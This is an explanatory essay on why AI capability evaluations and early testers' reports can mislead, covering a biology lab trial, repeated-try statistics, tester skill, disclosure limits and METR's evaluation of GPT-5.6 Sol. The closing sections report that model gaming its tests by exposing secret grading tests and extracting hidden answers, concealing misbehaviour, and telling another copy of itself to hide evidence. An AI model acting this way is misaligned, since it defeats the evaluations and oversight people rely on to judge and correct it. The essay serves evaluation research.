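The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The group with the models did very slightly worse on the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance.

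Only nine people finished all three core tasks, so the main result is weak evidence about whether the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point towards a modest benefit. Participants with the models kept cells alive about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the group with the models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. They also pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis and estimated that access to language models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They did this after the trial because the main comparison had so little power, so the estimate deserves less weight than a planned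 result.

The trial is the best available evidence on novices, and it does not support a confident claim that these models were either useless or dangerous. It suggests that computer-based tests overstate how useful models are in the lab. The models already outperformed experts on some biology benchmarks, yet they often gave novices the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. Participants with access to the models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones.

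Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder, and they did not ask participants to join the steps into one continuous project. But newer models, specialised biology tools or users with more practice could increase the benefit. The trial cannot show what a helpful-only model from late 2026 would add.

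### One success in ten tries

A tester and an evaluator can count success differently even when they test the same version on the same task. Suppose a model completes a task 20% of the time. A tester who tries ten times has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of seeing at least one success, and will probably report that the model can do it. A company might instead require eight successes in ten, a standard the same model would have less than one chance in 10,000 of meeting.

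| Tries | At least one success, if the model succeeds 20% of the time | At least one success, if it succeeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 5 | 67% | 23% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% |
| 50 | Over 99.9% | 92% |

The 50 tries don't all have to come from one person. If 50 testers each try once, and the model succeeds 5% of the time, there is a 92% chance that at least one tester sees a success. The public is likely to hear about that success and not about the failures, because most testers who saw a failure have little to report.

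The more useful way of counting depends on how much time or money a failure wastes and whether the user can recognise one. A hacker can rerun an attack for a small sum and knows at once whether it worked, so a 20% success rate is alarming. Someone growing cells from a model's instructions may lose a week before discovering that one ingredient was wrong, so reliability matters far more to them.

The figures in the table also hold only if the tries are independent. If a model fails because it lacks a piece of knowledge, asking it ten times will produce ten failures. Rewording the request or supplying a missing tool may then help more than asking again.

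Evaluators can make the opposite mistake by trying too few times. Kinniment and colleagues ran their agents only once on each task, at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model choose the most probable next token every time. The agents failed a task that asked them to count the dogs in an image stored on a server. When the team presented the work online, a surprised reader tried the task on the public ChatGPT, with no special software. He ran the script ChatGPT wrote and gave it only the error messages. The script downloaded an image-recognition model and produced reasonable counts.

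The same reader asked a publicly available browser agent to do a version of another task, which was to find the email addresses of people who had recently joined a company. The agent found two addresses in about 20 minutes, but they belonged to people who had joined within the past seven months, and the original task specified six months.

The team replied that it had never claimed GPT-4 could not count the dogs. Some of its agents had solved the task or come close at other times. It also wanted to know whether an agent could finish a task alone, whereas the reader had run the script and passed on the errors himself. ChatGPT might also have improved since the formal test. The reader answered that evaluators of dangerous capabilities should ask whether any agent could do the task within a reasonable number of tries.

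The reader was right about misuse. A criminal would relay an error message to the model, so a test that forbids all human help can miss what a person and a model can do together. The team's stricter rule makes sense for autonomous replication, where the concern is a model that can act without human help. People go wrong when they quote a result obtained under one rule as if it also applied to the other risk.

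### What testers bring with them

A tester's skill affects what a model appears able to do, even among professionals. When METR evaluated o1 for OpenAI in 2024, the software METR built around the model at first limited its performance. After METR tailored the software to o1, the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task. METR still judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because the model misused its tools. OpenAI had not told METR which tool-use format it had trained o1 on. Mowshowitz argued that fixing even some of these failures could have raised the result considerably.

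Practice with language models is not enough by itself. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to keep cells alive. Four in ten participants with the models never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret images and much of the work depended on how the cells looked.

Subject knowledge may matter more. An expert can discard a wrong suggestion almost without noticing and later remember the session as productive, while a novice can't tell which suggestions to discard. This could explain why scientists sometimes report great benefits from models that did little for novices in a laboratory, though Hong and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and did not test any experts.

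The specialists who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 were less impressed than its score on an automated design task would suggest, perhaps because they had spent long enough with it to see it develop a poor plan. Testers have less opportunity to notice this in a short task with a numerical score.

People are also poor judges of how much a model has helped them. Hong and colleagues asked both groups about the models' helpfulness in the second week and again in the eighth. Over that time, participants with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most useful resource. An impression formed in the first days of early access may therefore be too favourable, and people who have never had access may overestimate the help even more.

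### What testers can publish

Developers choose who gets early access, and not all of those testers speak publicly afterwards. A tester who found the model dull has little reason to write about it. One who relies on the developer's goodwill, as Labenz's company did, has a reason to leave out the worst findings. Commercial interest can also encourage praise, since a customer whose product depends on the new model benefits if the public expects great things from it.

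Secrecy can leave the public with a milder picture than the testers had. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI describes a red teamer who connected the model to tools for searching the literature, designing molecules and checking whether suppliers sold them. Andrew White told the *Financial Times* that a set-up closely resembling this one suggested a new nerve agent. But the card's example starts from a leukaemia drug, and OpenAI says only that someone could use the same method to look for alternatives to dangerous compounds.

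The tester also ordered one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier knew of the university connection or had made a mistake. Publishing the harmless version was the responsible choice, but because of it, readers of the card and readers of the newspaper could reasonably have different fears.

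METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026) is an unusually open example. METR had the final version of the model and another that OpenAI called "railfree", a name that suggests fewer guardrails. It could also read the model's unedited chain of thought. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report.

METR understood that OpenAI would review its report only for confidential information, and it says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. It also warns that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Few early testers explain their terms this clearly. Readers can accept METR's account as honest while remembering that a report less welcome to OpenAI might never have been published.

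### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270?

A formal finding can involve a lot of judgement, even though having a number can make it look more solid than an anecdote. METR's main number for GPT-5.6 Sol is an example. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* (2026), METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

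GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR then had to decide how to count cheating attempts, much as evaluators have to decide how to count refusals. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 20 tasks of the same length. It solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 50% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. The table shows these rates alongside METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

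| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the invented example | Time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 30% | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 50% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | 70% | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure and gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, which Transformer describes as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. This figure may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success is harder to defend, since a program that only fools the marker is useless to a client who wants working software. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data from several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval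 around the resulting 71-hour estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research work, but it based this on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. It also judged that the model's capacity for self-improvement fell short of "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety policy. Both conclusions are plausible, but they are closer to informed opinion than readers might assume from a figure as precise as "11.3 hours", and they rely partly on information from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

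An early user who reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished a week's work could have been describing a real success, easy work or cheating that nobody noticed. METR adds that the wording of a task and the prompts in the surrounding software can affect how often a model cheats. Two careful testers could therefore see quite different behaviour from the same model weights.

Setting a threshold takes judgement even when the measurement is sound. In its 2024 trial, OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 out of 10 as a cause for concern, though it also tried other cut-offs. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI admitted that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that the answer would change as laboratory services became easier to buy. An early tester and an official could therefore have agreed on every score but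 disagreed about whether GPT-4's help was alarming or tolerable.

The cheating can also be interpreted in more than one way. METR saw the model cheat, and OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because such visible faults suggest that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. It credited OpenAI with not training the model's chain of thought to look innocent, and with monitoring its internal use closely. But in one of the incidents, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR expects to be more worried if a later model shows far fewer faults, because testers working only before release could not tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.
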